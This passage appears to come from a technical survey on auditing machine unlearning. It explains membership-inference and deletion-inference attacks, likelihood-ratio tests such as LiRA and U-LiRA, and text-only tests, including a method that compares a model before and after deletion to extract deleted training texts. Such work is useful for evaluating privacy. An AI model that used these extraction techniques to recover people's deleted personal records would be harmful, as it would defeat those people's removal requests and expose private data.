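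They illustrate the SWAP test with six items. On a retrained model, an attack gives items A to F probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 of having been forgotten. It flags everything at 0.5 or above, so it flags A, E and F. A slightly flawed unlearning method raises the probability by 0.1 for each item it was supposed to forget, and a worse method raises it by 0.2. The middle columns show the share of forgotten items flagged minus the share of test items flagged:

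| Model | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Slightly flawed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Worse | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A simpler correction would use one split and subtract the retrained model's score. This works when A, B and C are forgotten, but when D, E and F are forgotten, all three models have the same score, so both flawed methods look perfect after the subtraction.

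Tu and colleagues tried the SWAP test on image classifiers that had to forget a tenth of their training data. Retraining scored 0.993, the best approximate method 0.888, and the untouched original model 0.587. They attribute the last score, which is high for a model that has forgotten nothing, partly to weak attacks, which assess one item at a time. The SWAP test still ranked the methods more sensibly than a plain membership inference attack, whose AUC on the forget and test sets made the untouched model look better than all six approximate methods.

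A guarantee of (ε,δ)-unlearning for every forget set also limits the advantage:

advantage ≤ 2 × [1 − (2 − 2δ) / (1 + e^ε)].

The proof uses the unlearned-or-retrained game. When the adversary draws from the forget set, replacing the unlearned model with a retrained one can change the probability of the answer "forgotten" by at most the expression in square brackets, because any test between these two models has error rates that sum to at least (2 − 2δ) / (1 + e^ε). The same holds when the adversary draws from the test set. The advantage against a retrained model is zero, so the advantage against the unlearned model is at most the sum of the two changes.

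With δ = 0, the advantage is at most 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.92 for ε = 1. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the limit is uninformative because it is above 1, the largest possible advantage. Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured how large ε must be for various methods. The minimum was very small for certified methods but regularly in the tens or higher for methods without a proof, so the limit doesn't constrain the advantage for those.

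The implication also holds in only one direction. Suppose gradient ascent raises the loss on every patient letter to about 5, whether or not the letter was in the forget set. The adversary cannot tell forgotten letters from unseen ones, so the advantage is zero. But a retrained model would have a loss of about 3 on the same letters, so the adversary could easily tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

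The forget set is also random, whereas real deletion requests may cluster, for example if many patients of one clinic ask together. Tu and colleagues note that their proofs do not readily extend to such cases, and that unlearning related items tends to be harder. Their score measures how well a method forgets random items, and the method may do worse on the items people actually ask to have removed.

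### What the adversary may see

Each game also needs a rule for whether the adversary gets the weights, the token probabilities or only generated text. An adversary with only text has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which is much harder than reading them directly.

Hayes and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods come without a stated threat model, a description of what the adversary knows and can do. They therefore assume a strong adversary who knows the training procedure and can sample similar data. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) explain why papers differ in how much access they give the adversary. Researchers evaluating a method usually grant generous access because they want to find any trace that remains, while those demonstrating a practical threat restrict themselves to what an outsider could get.

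An attack's accuracy can also depend on what the attacker already knows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran each attack in two modes. In the first, an auditor who knew which images were in the training data chose the best decision threshold. In the second, an attacker had to set the threshold using only models trained on other data. On their standard image classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA was 74% accurate in the first mode and 67% in the second, while an attack based on estimated quantiles of the loss was 80.5% accurate in both. An auditor's result can therefore overstate what an outsider could do.

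### Comparing the model before and after

Exact retraining passes every test on the final model, because the final model is a retrained model. But an observer who kept the original model, or a record of its outputs, can compare the original with the retrained model.

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg et al., 2022) uses sums to illustrate the problem. If a hospital publishes the sum of its patients' ages before and after deleting one record, neither sum reveals much about anyone, but the difference between them is the deleted patient's age.

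Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, were the first to show this for membership inference. Their adversary trains its own original model, deletes items from the data one at a time, and retrains after each deletion. It then trains a classifier to tell from the two models' outputs on an item whether that item was the one deleted. Against one decision tree, an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5. The attack that used both versions had an AUC of 0.89, even though the unlearning was exact, so the deletion exposed information that was hard to infer from the original model alone.

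Gao and colleagues formalized this as a game. The challenger shows the adversary two items from the training data, deletes one of them and retrains the model. The adversary queries the model before and after the deletion, then guesses which item was deleted. Their attack picks the item whose loss rose more.

The attack is easiest to explain when training finds the lowest possible average loss. After the deletion, the new model minimizes the average loss on the remaining items, so that average cannot have gone up. The old model minimized the average loss on the full dataset. The deleted item's loss therefore cannot have gone down, because then the new model would have a lower average loss on the full dataset than the old one. In experiments on two small datasets, the attack was right 99.8% of the time against linear regression and between 72% and 80% of the time against neural networks.

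Language models have the same problem. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned a model on a dataset, then went back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of the data. Their attacker has the first half of each deleted text and both models' probabilities for the next token. It scores each possible token as

score = log p_after + w × (log p_before − log p_after),

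where w is a number greater than 1. Setting w = 1 would simply give the original model's predictions. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the models, which favours tokens that became less probable when the data was removed. The attacker also ignores tokens that the original model considered very unlikely.

On texts from the MUSE benchmark, using Microsoft's small model Phi-1.5, the retrained model alone completed 0.4% of the deleted texts exactly, the original model completed 10.1%, and the two together completed 22.4%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the rate rose only from 38.4% for the original model to 43.8% for both. The important comparison is with the original model, because an attacker who kept it could already extract some of the data, and the deletion let that attacker extract more. This is a realistic risk for models with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot recall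 old copies.

Limiting what each version of the model outputs can reduce the leak. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the model output only its highest confidence value, but failed when it output only the predicted label. Training with differential privacy also stopped the attack. Gao and colleagues show that strong enough differential privacy prevents this whole class of attacks, though it lowers accuracy or requires more data.

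Access to both versions of the model can also expose people who never asked for deletion. In the three-way game of Fu and colleagues, the adversary queries both models and decides whether an item was forgotten, retained or never seen. Running an ordinary membership inference attack on each model separately works poorly, partly because the two results can imply something impossible, such as an item joining the training data during unlearning. Their attack instead uses the differences between the two models' outputs. On one image dataset, with unlearning by sharding, it was right 95.6% of the time.

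They also report that unlearning makes retained data easier to recognise. On one dataset, an older attack identified 80% of retained images as training data before retraining and 91% after. This is weak evidence on its own, because the attack would show the same rise if it had started labelling more images of every kind as training data. A stronger result is that their attack on both models identified retained items up to 22.7% more accurately than the best attack on either model alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that retained data was easier to identify using both models together, and that a likelihood-ratio test did this better than a decision tree.

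### Who has to prove what

If the null hypothesis is that the data was never trained on, the accuser bears the burden of proof. A low false positive rate then protects a developer who did remove the data. But a test with too few models or a poor attack will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis even when a trace remains, which benefits the developer and leaves the patient unprotected.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer means reversing the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that a trace larger than the agreed tolerance remains, and the developer must produce enough evidence to reject it. The false positive rate is then the chance that a failed deletion passes, and a weak test makes it harder for the developer to show that deletion succeeded.

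Suppose the hospital and a regulator agree that unlearning may shift the mean loss on a record by at most 0.1. The standard deviation between models is 0.2, as before, and the hospital measures a shift of 0.05. Each side may be wrong 5% of the time. The range of shifts compatible with the data depends on how many models the hospital tested:

| Models of each kind | Compatible shifts | Can the accuser show a difference? | Can the hospital show it is within 0.1? |
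|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.16 to 0.26 | no | no |
| 100 | 0.003 to 0.097 | yes | yes |

With five models of each kind, whoever has the burden of proof loses. With a hundred, both sides can prove their point: the unlearned models do differ from the retrained ones, but by less than the tolerance. (A real standard would also have to limit differences in spread, which this example ignores.)

The second row also shows why "identical to a retrained model" is a difficult standard. With enough models, a test will fail any approximate method, however small the difference. Ribero and colleagues add that some differences are harmless side effects of the unlearning procedure, unrelated to the forgotten data. They propose a relative test, which measures whether the unlearned model's distribution is closer to that of retrained models or that of the original.

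A relative test avoids failing a method for trivial differences, but it can be too lenient. Suppose the mean loss on a record is 1.1 for original models, 3.0 for retrained models and 2.2 for unlearned ones. The unlearned models pass because they are closer to the retrained models than to the original ones. But the remaining gap of 0.8 is four standard deviations, so an adversary could tell unlearned models from retrained ones almost every time. A relative test can show that a method removed most of the trace, but a patient who wants her record to be undetectable needs a test with a fixed tolerance for the remaining gap.

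Placing the burden on the developer makes practical sense, because the developer has the training data and can retrain models, which an outsider usually cannot do. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, envisions developers producing evidence of compliance that users and auditors can check independently. Users and auditors need more than the model's answers for this, since the developer controls those too. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) constructed responses that passed output-based tests about 97% of the time without changing the model's internal representations.

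## Testing from generated text alone

Many interfaces return generated text without token probabilities, so an adversary who uses one cannot compute the loss on the patient's record and has to work from samples of the model's output. The likelihood-ratio test for this situation goes back to *Approximate Data Deletion in Generative Models* (Kong and Alfeld, 2022), which tested models that generate points and images, not language models.

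### Kong and Alfeld's deletion test

This is a version of the original-or-retrained game in which the tester only draws m samples from the model. The null hypothesis is that it is the retrained one. (Kong and Alfeld label the hypotheses the other way round.)

For samples y₁, …, yₘ, the test statistic is

LR = (1/m) × [log P_retrained(y₁)/P_original(y₁) + … + log P_retrained(yₘ)/P_original(yₘ)].

LR is positive on average if the samples come from the retrained model and negative on average if they come from the original. The tester therefore rejects the null hypothesis when LR is low. If both distributions are known, no other test on the samples does better, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

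Usually they aren't, because the whole purpose of approximate unlearning is to avoid retraining. Kong and Alfeld estimate the ratio from the training data instead. They train a classifier to tell deleted items from retained ones, entering each retained item twice because it belongs to both the full dataset and the retain set. If f(y) is the classifier's probability that y belongs with the deleted items, N the size of the training set and N′ the number of deletions, then

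estimated ratio = N/(N − N′) × (1 − f(y))/(1 + f(y)).

Suppose a hospital deletes 100 of 1,000 letters and the classifier gives a generated letter an f of 0.2. The estimated ratio of the retrained model's likelihood to the original's is 0.74, so the original model is about 1.35 times as likely to write that letter. For images, where a simple classifier may be inadequate, a neural network is trained to estimate the ratio.

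Their main guarantee assumes that the training method is consistent in a strong sense: with enough data, the model's probability for every possible output is within a factor c of the true one, and c approaches 1 as the data grows. There is then an estimator whose LR is, with high probability, off by at most 2 × (log c + log c′), where c′ is the factor for the retain set. If both factors are 1.05, the error can be as large as 0.2. Deleting a few records may change LR by far less than that, and then the guarantee doesn't help. The estimator in the proof also comes from fitting a second consistent method to both datasets, so the proof doesn't cover the neural networks used for images. A more direct result, which applies to any estimator, is that the error in LR is no larger than the largest error in the estimator's log ratio.

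In one experiment, Kong and Alfeld drew 400 points in the plane from eight clusters and deleted a random share of the points in four of them. They fitted a simple model with an explicit formula for its probabilities, so they could compare the estimated ratio with the exact one. With a fifth of the points in those four clusters deleted, the LR values for original and retrained models were clearly separated.

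Kong and Alfeld then trained image generators on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, deleting 10% to 40% of either the even-labeled or the odd-labeled images. With 1,000 generated images per test and 100 repeats, they could clearly separate the original model from the retrained one in most cases. These deletions were large, up to about a fifth of the training set. They warn that estimating the ratio may be hard on large modern datasets.

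### What changes for language models

A language model gives a probability for any text, so a tester who has both the original and a retrained model can compute the likelihood ratio directly instead of estimating it. If the retrained model gives a generated letter a log probability of −42.0 and the original gives it −41.2, that letter contributes −0.8 to the sum. The model under test only has to return text, because the formula uses the probabilities of the two reference models. The tester also needs to know the prompt and the sampling settings, because they change the probabilities.

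The hospital could run this test on its own models, but an outsider with only a text interface cannot compute either number. The outsider could estimate the token probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. This is slow for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.001 appears about ten times in 10,000 replies.

### How many samples a test needs

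The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one sample provides on average. Here it is the average of log P_retrained(y)/P_tested(y) over texts y that the retrained model generates, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For a fixed false positive rate, the best test's miss rate falls roughly as

FNR ≈ exp(−m × KL).

To get the miss rate down to 1%, the number of samples times the KL divergence per sample must be about 4.6 nats. That takes about 46,000 samples if random generations provide 0.0001 nats each, but only about ten if the tester has prompts that provide 0.5 nats each.

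These numbers differ because few random replies concern the deleted data. Suppose a reply about the deleted patient carries 0.5 nats and every other reply carries none. If one random reply in 5,000 is about her, the average is 0.0001 nats, and about nine of 46,000 random replies would be about her. A tester should therefore look for prompts on which the two models are likely to differ, such as the opening of a deleted letter. This requires some idea of what was in the forget set, which a patient checking her own record has but a stranger may not.

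The rule also underestimates the number of samples needed, because it describes how fast the miss rate falls but doesn't account for keeping the false positive rate low. For two very similar models, the sum of the log ratios is nearly normal, and its means under the two hypotheses are √(2 × m × KL) standard deviations apart. With 46,000 samples and a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, a test with a 1% miss rate has a false positive rate of about 24%. Reducing both error rates to 1% takes about 108,000 samples.

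### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester who cannot compute the ratio can still check whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the company's interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions where two completions have the same token. If completions from the same source match each other more than completions from different sources, the models differ.

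The test prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. The test had to detect reduced numerical precision and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. With an average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, it had a median power of 77.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

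The test result depended on the prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia snippets and general instructions but failed on programming problems. A pass on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model would pass on another, and a test that uses prompts unrelated to the forget set could miss traces of that data which related prompts would reveal.

If the tester can also read the trusted copy's probabilities, one answer per prompt from the tested model may be enough. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores that answer and ranks it among many answers from the trusted copy. The number is typically 100, according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high, low or middle ranks reveal a difference.

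For unlearning, though, these tests are too sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the forgotten data. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a thousand examples of computer code and tested it on Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. They suggest that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and that this may matter for unlearning. A hospital that unlearns by further training may change what the model writes about subjects unrelated to the deleted record.

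### Fixed models and training procedures

A more basic problem is that the test can also tell two retrained models apart. If two models give different probabilities to even one text that the tester can sample, the KL divergence between them is above zero, and enough samples bring the miss rate as close to zero as the tester likes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can be told apart by their generated text, and that a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) can be enough to make them distinguishable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces part of the difference to the random initial weights, which give each model token preferences that remain detectable throughout training.

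Given enough samples, a test that compares one unlearned model with one retrained model will reject the null hypothesis even if the unlearning was exact, because models trained with different random seeds differ. Kong and Alfeld's image experiments have this weakness, since they trained only one retrained model for each deletion set and their 100 repeats drew new images from the same models. The deletion had a real effect, as the deleted digits became rarer in the retrained models' output, but the separation in likelihood ratios may be partly due to the seeds.

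The hypotheses have to be about training procedures. Under the null hypothesis, somebody trained the model on the retain set with a random seed, and the likelihood of the m samples is

average over retraining runs θ of [P_θ(y₁) × … × P_θ(yₘ)].

The average is outside the product because all the samples come from the same run. Drawing more samples gives more information about that run, but none about how much runs vary.

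Suppose a tester estimates a score from generated text, and the true score varies between runs as the loss did in the earlier example (means of 3.0 and 3.3, standard deviation 0.2). Each sampled text adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the best balanced accuracy at telling unlearned models from retrained ones, and the accuracy at telling apart two particular retrained models whose true scores are 2.9 and 3.1.

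| Samples | Two particular retrained models | Unlearned or retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 76% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 77% |

With 10,000 samples, the tester can tell the two retrained models apart almost perfectly, although neither ever trained on the record. The tester's accuracy in judging whether a model ever trained on the record levels off at 77%, the limit for an adversary who knows each model's score exactly.

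The loss on an individual fact can differ greatly between retraining runs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts and built reference models without the facts to be forgotten. They rebuilt the reference models several times and measured how much the loss on each of those facts shifted. The 90th percentile of the shift was 0.93 nats in the median model family and 2.92 in the noisiest. A tester with only one reference model could mistake a shift of that size for a trace of the data, so Yang and Yeung use the 90th-percentile shift as the tolerance within which an unlearned model counts as equivalent to a retrained one.

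The average divergence between runs is a useful baseline, which *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) defines as the expected KL divergence between two models drawn at random from all the seeds. But an average can hide unusual runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine of the PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters and found that the two whose loss had spiked in training were much further from the others. A tester whose reference models included no such run would probably flag the next model with a loss spike as unlearned.

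Training many reference models takes a lot of compute, but it can sometimes be avoided. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to let a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from hers. Models remember texts from late in training better than earlier ones, so a derived model should give the later texts higher probability. If the other model is independent and the developer shuffled her data at random, every order was equally likely. The test measures the correlation between training order and probability, then compares it with the correlations for reshuffled orders. This gives an exact false positive rate without any retraining.

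They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation this strong would have had a chance of about one in 100 million or less under independence. With generated text alone, the version of the test that needs no retraining took several hundred thousand tokens. A few hundred tokens were enough if the developer also repeated the last part of training, for example the final 1%, on reshuffled data.

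However, this method tests whether a model derives from a particular training run, rather than whether it has forgotten data. An approximately unlearned model derives from the original training run, so the test might well flag it for that reason alone, while passing a model retrained in a new random order. To test for forgetting in the same way, the tester would need something random about the forget set, such as the random assignment to forget and test sets that Tu and colleagues use. A patient's deletion request involves no such randomness, so the tester has to compare the unlearned model with several retrained ones.

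### Recognising an unlearned model from its answers

Approximate unlearning can leave a recognisable style. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell original models from unlearned ones, using either the models' written answers or the internal activations from which they compute the next token. The unlearned models had forgotten hazardous knowledge through negative preference optimization or RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

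Results varied much more with text alone. According to Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the classifier detected RMU from answers to general-knowledge questions with 54% accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters, 79% for one with 8 billion and 96% for one with 34 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Negative preference optimization was much easier to detect, with 99% to 100% accuracy on the smallest model. The classifier also needed training on general-knowledge questions. When it was trained only on questions about hazardous subjects, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to 52% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

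These experiments show that someone who knows the original model can often tell that it has been edited. They do not show that the forgotten data left a trace, because they compared unlearned models only with the originals, not with retrained models. A retrained model would also differ from the original, as would one fine-tuned on something harmless. Chen, Pal and colleagues still see a practical risk, because an attacker who recognises a model as unlearned knows that it is worth trying to recover the forgotten data.

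Working out what a model forgot is much harder from text. In *FUMA*, published in 2025 as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made copies of Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer. The attacker had to pick the unlearned question out of five. OpenAI's GPT-4, reading the model's answers to all five, was right 22.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When all the questions were on one topic and it had two guesses, it was right 52% of the time, against 40% for guessing, so the answers contained a little information. Attacks that used the loss were about as weak. With access to the model's weights, the best attack found the question 99% of the time by comparing gradients in the small added layers that held the unlearning update with gradients in the rest of the network.

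## Estimating the ratio separately for each text

A tester who can read token probabilities can compute the loss on the patient's record without sampling any text. But a likelihood ratio also requires the distributions of that loss among unlearned and retrained models, which the tester has to estimate by training models. The usual method comes from LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues devised for ordinary membership inference.

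### From weights to four numbers

For a model's complete set of weights θ, the ratio that LiRA tries to approximate is

Λ(θ) = p(θ | trained on the example) / p(θ | not trained on the example).

No formula gives the probability that a training run ends at particular weights, and each run gives only one sample from that distribution. LiRA makes the problem manageable with three replacements.

It replaces the weights with a single score, based on the probability the model gives to the example. To estimate the unknown distributions of that score, the attacker trains shadow models on random datasets, half of which contain the example, and records the score each model gives it. The attacker then replaces the two resulting histograms with normal curves, which leaves only four numbers to estimate, a mean and a standard deviation for each curve. Finally, the attacker computes the example's score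 under the model being attacked and divides the height of one curve at that score by the height of the other.

This only works if the scores are roughly normal. In an image classifier, the probability p of the correct label bunches up near 0 or 1, and the loss bunches up near zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the logit,

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

which turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into scores of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

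A curve fitted to the shadow models' scores extends beyond the observed scores, so an attacker can use it to set a cut-off for an FPR of 0.1% or less, provided the true distribution has the same tail. The attacker could instead count how many shadow models have a more extreme score, but with 100 shadow models that never saw the example, counting cannot reach an FPR below 1%.

The table shows what each ingredient added on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models. Each image was in the training data of half of them, so they could use the same models for every image.

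| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss cut-off for all images | 0.0% |
| A separate cut-off for each image | 1.7% |
| The same, on the logit scale | 1.9% |
| The same, with fitted normal curves | 5.6% |
| The same, also querying flipped and shifted copies of the image | 8.4% |

### Why separate rules win

Early membership inference attacks were population attacks, which use one cut-off for every example, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). LiRA is a per-example attack.

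Suppose the hospital has to forget two texts. Retrained models have an average loss of 1.0 on a standard consent form and 4.0 on a letter full of unusual names. Unlearning overshoots slightly and raises both averages by 0.3. The standard deviation between models is 0.1 throughout. (The numbers are invented.)

With a separate rule for each text, the tester puts the cut-off at 1.15 for the form and 4.15 for the letter. Each cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations from both of that text's means, so the tester is right about 93% of the time. A shared cut-off can suit only one of the texts. At 1.15, the tester is still right 93% of the time on the form, but every model has a loss above 1.15 on the letter, so the tester always answers "unlearned" there and is right half the time, which brings the average down to 72%. With ten kinds of text whose losses are all this far apart, a shared cut-off gives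 the right answer in 54% of cases.

A shared rule could flag several bands of losses, such as those between 1.15 and 2.5 and those above 4.15. That works for two texts but not for a forget set whose losses fill the whole range. If the average retrained loss varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, no rule based only on the loss can be right more than 56% of the time. Separate rules for each text are still right 93% of the time, because unlearned and retrained losses on any one text are as easy to tell apart as before.

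Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model. They trained GPT-2 on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences, then tried to identify which sentences it had been trained on. The single loss cut-off had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing, while LiRA reached 65.6%. Two older attacks that also adjusted for each sentence's difficulty, but without fitting curves, came within half a percentage point of LiRA. For text, nearly all of the gain in balanced accuracy therefore came from treating each sentence separately.

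### Adding the unlearning step

To adapt LiRA to unlearning, a tester replaces the curve for models that trained on the example with one for models that trained on it and then unlearned it. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) proposed such an adaptation, called LiRA-for-unlearning, in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. Their attacker knows the unlearning algorithm and applies it to every shadow model, with many different forget sets, to learn what scores a forgotten example gets.

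Pawelczyk and colleagues developed a similar test at the same time and called it LiRA-Forget. It judges a whole forget set at once. If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_J are the model's losses on the J forgotten texts, the statistic is

Λ = [p_unlearned(ℓ₁) × … × p_unlearned(ℓ_J)] / [p_retrained(ℓ₁) × … × p_retrained(ℓ_J)].

Multiplying the ratios for separate texts can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If each of 20 records gives a ratio of 1.2, the product is about 38. This product is correct only if the losses on different records vary independently from model to model. Often they don't, because a training run that ends with a high loss on one patient letter will tend to have a high loss on others. In the extreme case where all 20 losses move together, the other 19 records add no evidence to the first, and the true ratio is still 1.2.

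Pawelczyk and colleagues used only ten shadow models, divided between the two hypotheses, to test in-context unlearning. This method leaves the weights unchanged and puts the forgotten examples into the prompt with wrong labels, followed by a few correctly labelled ones. On a question-answering dataset with ten deletions, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 1% was 2.5% on the original model and 1.4% after unlearning, compared with 1% for guessing. In their classification experiments, the method left less trace of the forgotten examples than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons.

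This is limited evidence of forgetting. The attack already performed poorly against the original model, which had certainly trained on the data, so its performance could not drop much further. The result also applies only while the special prompt is in place, because removing the prompt restores the original model.

Hayes and colleagues named their version U-LiRA and tested it on the largest scale. To decide whether a model has unlearned a patient's record, the tester proceeds as follows:

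1. Draw a random dataset that includes the record.
2. Train a model on it.
3. Apply the unlearning method to that model to remove the record.
4. Train a second model from scratch on the same dataset without the record.
5. Note the score that each of these two final models gives the record.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are enough scores, for instance 100 of each kind.
7. Fit one normal curve to the scores from unlearned models and another to the scores from retrained models.
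8. Read the score that the model under test gives the record, and find the height of each curve there.
9. Divide the height of the "unlearned" curve by the sum of the two heights. Answer "trained on, then unlearned" if the result is above one half.

The number in step 9 is the probability that the model is an unlearned one, if both kinds are equally common. In the earlier example with means of 3.0 and 3.3, a loss of 3.4 had a likelihood ratio of 6.5, which gives a probability of 6.5 / 7.5, or 87%. The one-half threshold is equivalent to a ratio of 1, so a tester who wants a low FPR has to use a higher threshold.

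### What each replacement can cost

Reducing the weights to one score can weaken the test but cannot strengthen it, by the post-processing property. If gradient ascent restores a normal loss on the record but leaves a low loss on a paraphrase, a test based only on the record's loss will not detect this.

The shadow models must also resemble the model under test. A developer can reuse its own training code, but an outsider has to guess how the model was trained. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack worked just as well when the shadow models' training data had no overlap with the tested model's, and that a slightly different network design had a minimal effect. The TPR fell when the shadow data came from a different source. The most important thing to guess correctly was how the developer had flipped, shifted or masked the training images.

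Step 1 of U-LiRA also departs from the definition of (ε,δ)-unlearning, which fixes the training data and lets only the randomness of training vary. U-LiRA draws a new dataset each time, so its curves also include variation caused by changes in the other training examples. This makes the curves wider, so a model that would fail a test with fixed data may pass.

The curves are unreliable when there are too few shadow models. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the attack quickly got worse below 64 models. With so few, it worked better to estimate a separate mean for each example but a single standard deviation for all of them.

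With ten models per curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%. If the estimate is 24% too small, a tester who wants an FPR of 0.1% will set the cut-off at what seems to be 3.09 standard deviations from the retrained mean but is really only 2.35. The true FPR is then about 1%, ten times what the tester intended.

Using more models does not help if the losses aren't normally distributed. Suppose retrained models have normally distributed losses with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.2, while unlearned models have a loss very close to either 2.8 or 3.2, half the time each. Both groups then have the same mean and standard deviation, so U-LiRA fits the same normal curve to both and does no better than chance, even though their histograms are clearly different.

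Hayes and colleagues constructed a case like this, in which U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. They then replaced the normal curves with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump at each observed score and adds the bumps up, and accuracy rose to nearly 80%. For one of the real images in their experiments, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. They point out that a developer can easily give any model such two-peaked scores without retraining it, and so could pass U-LiRA without removing anything.

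### Ten thousand unlearned image classifiers

To find out how much the choice of attack matters, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They ran each unlearning method 40 times on each classifier, each time with a different forget set of 200 images, all from one class, for a total of 10,240 runs per method. Half of the models served as shadow models and half as targets. Each image had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never trained on it.

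The population attack used for comparison came from Kurmanji and colleagues and was the strongest of several tried. It trains a simple classifier on half of the images to tell forgotten from unseen ones by the target model's outputs, then applies it to the other half. This gives the attack an advantage over U-LiRA, because it learns from labelled examples on the same model it attacks.

Before any unlearning, both attacks were right on more than 78% of images. The two best unlearning methods were SCRUB and SPARSITY. SCRUB, devised by Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SPARSITY trains further on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. Both methods reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 55%, so a developer who used only that attack might conclude that very little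 trace of the forget set remained. On the same models, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, which implies an accuracy of up to about 65%.

The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be enough to choose between methods, but not to measure how much information about the data each one leaves in the model.

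In these experiments, the models in the "never trained on" group had also gone through unlearning, but with other images as the forget set. The formal definition of U-LiRA uses retrained models for this group. The substitution makes the result stronger evidence of a trace, because any general side effect of unlearning appears in both groups and cannot help the attacker.

The percentages may still be higher than they would be for a carefully trained model. Hayes and colleagues trained their classifiers without the usual random flips and shifts of the images, to match earlier unlearning papers, and the classifiers reached only 73% accuracy on new images. Carlini and colleagues had found that models trained with such alterations are harder to attack. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations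 often overstated LiRA's power because they attacked models that were overconfident on their training data.

U-LiRA's verdict on a single image also depended on chance. Hayes and colleagues took one image whose two fitted curves were well separated and made 100 models that had forgotten it. The models differed only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA gave an average probability of more than 0.9 that the image had been in the training set, yet it was wrong about ten of the 100 models.

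### Planted examples in a language model

The language experiment used PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompts with good answers, plus 300 planted examples: 100 strings of random characters, 100 questions answered with private information such as a named person's salary, and 100 questions with false answers. After 15 epochs (passes through the data), the model could reproduce the answer to every planted example.

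They made 20 models with the planted examples and 20 without, each with a different ordering of the data. From each of the first 20, they then unlearned one of the three groups, using either gradient ascent or further training on the retain set. Ten models of each kind supplied the curves and the other ten were the targets. (The paper gives a total of 2,400 models, which is 20 × 20 × 3 × 2. Its description implies 160: the 20 models without planted examples, the 20 with them, and 120 unlearned versions.)

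U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below about 80%, except on the random strings. The population attack was much less accurate, so unlearning would again have seemed to work if tested only with that attack.

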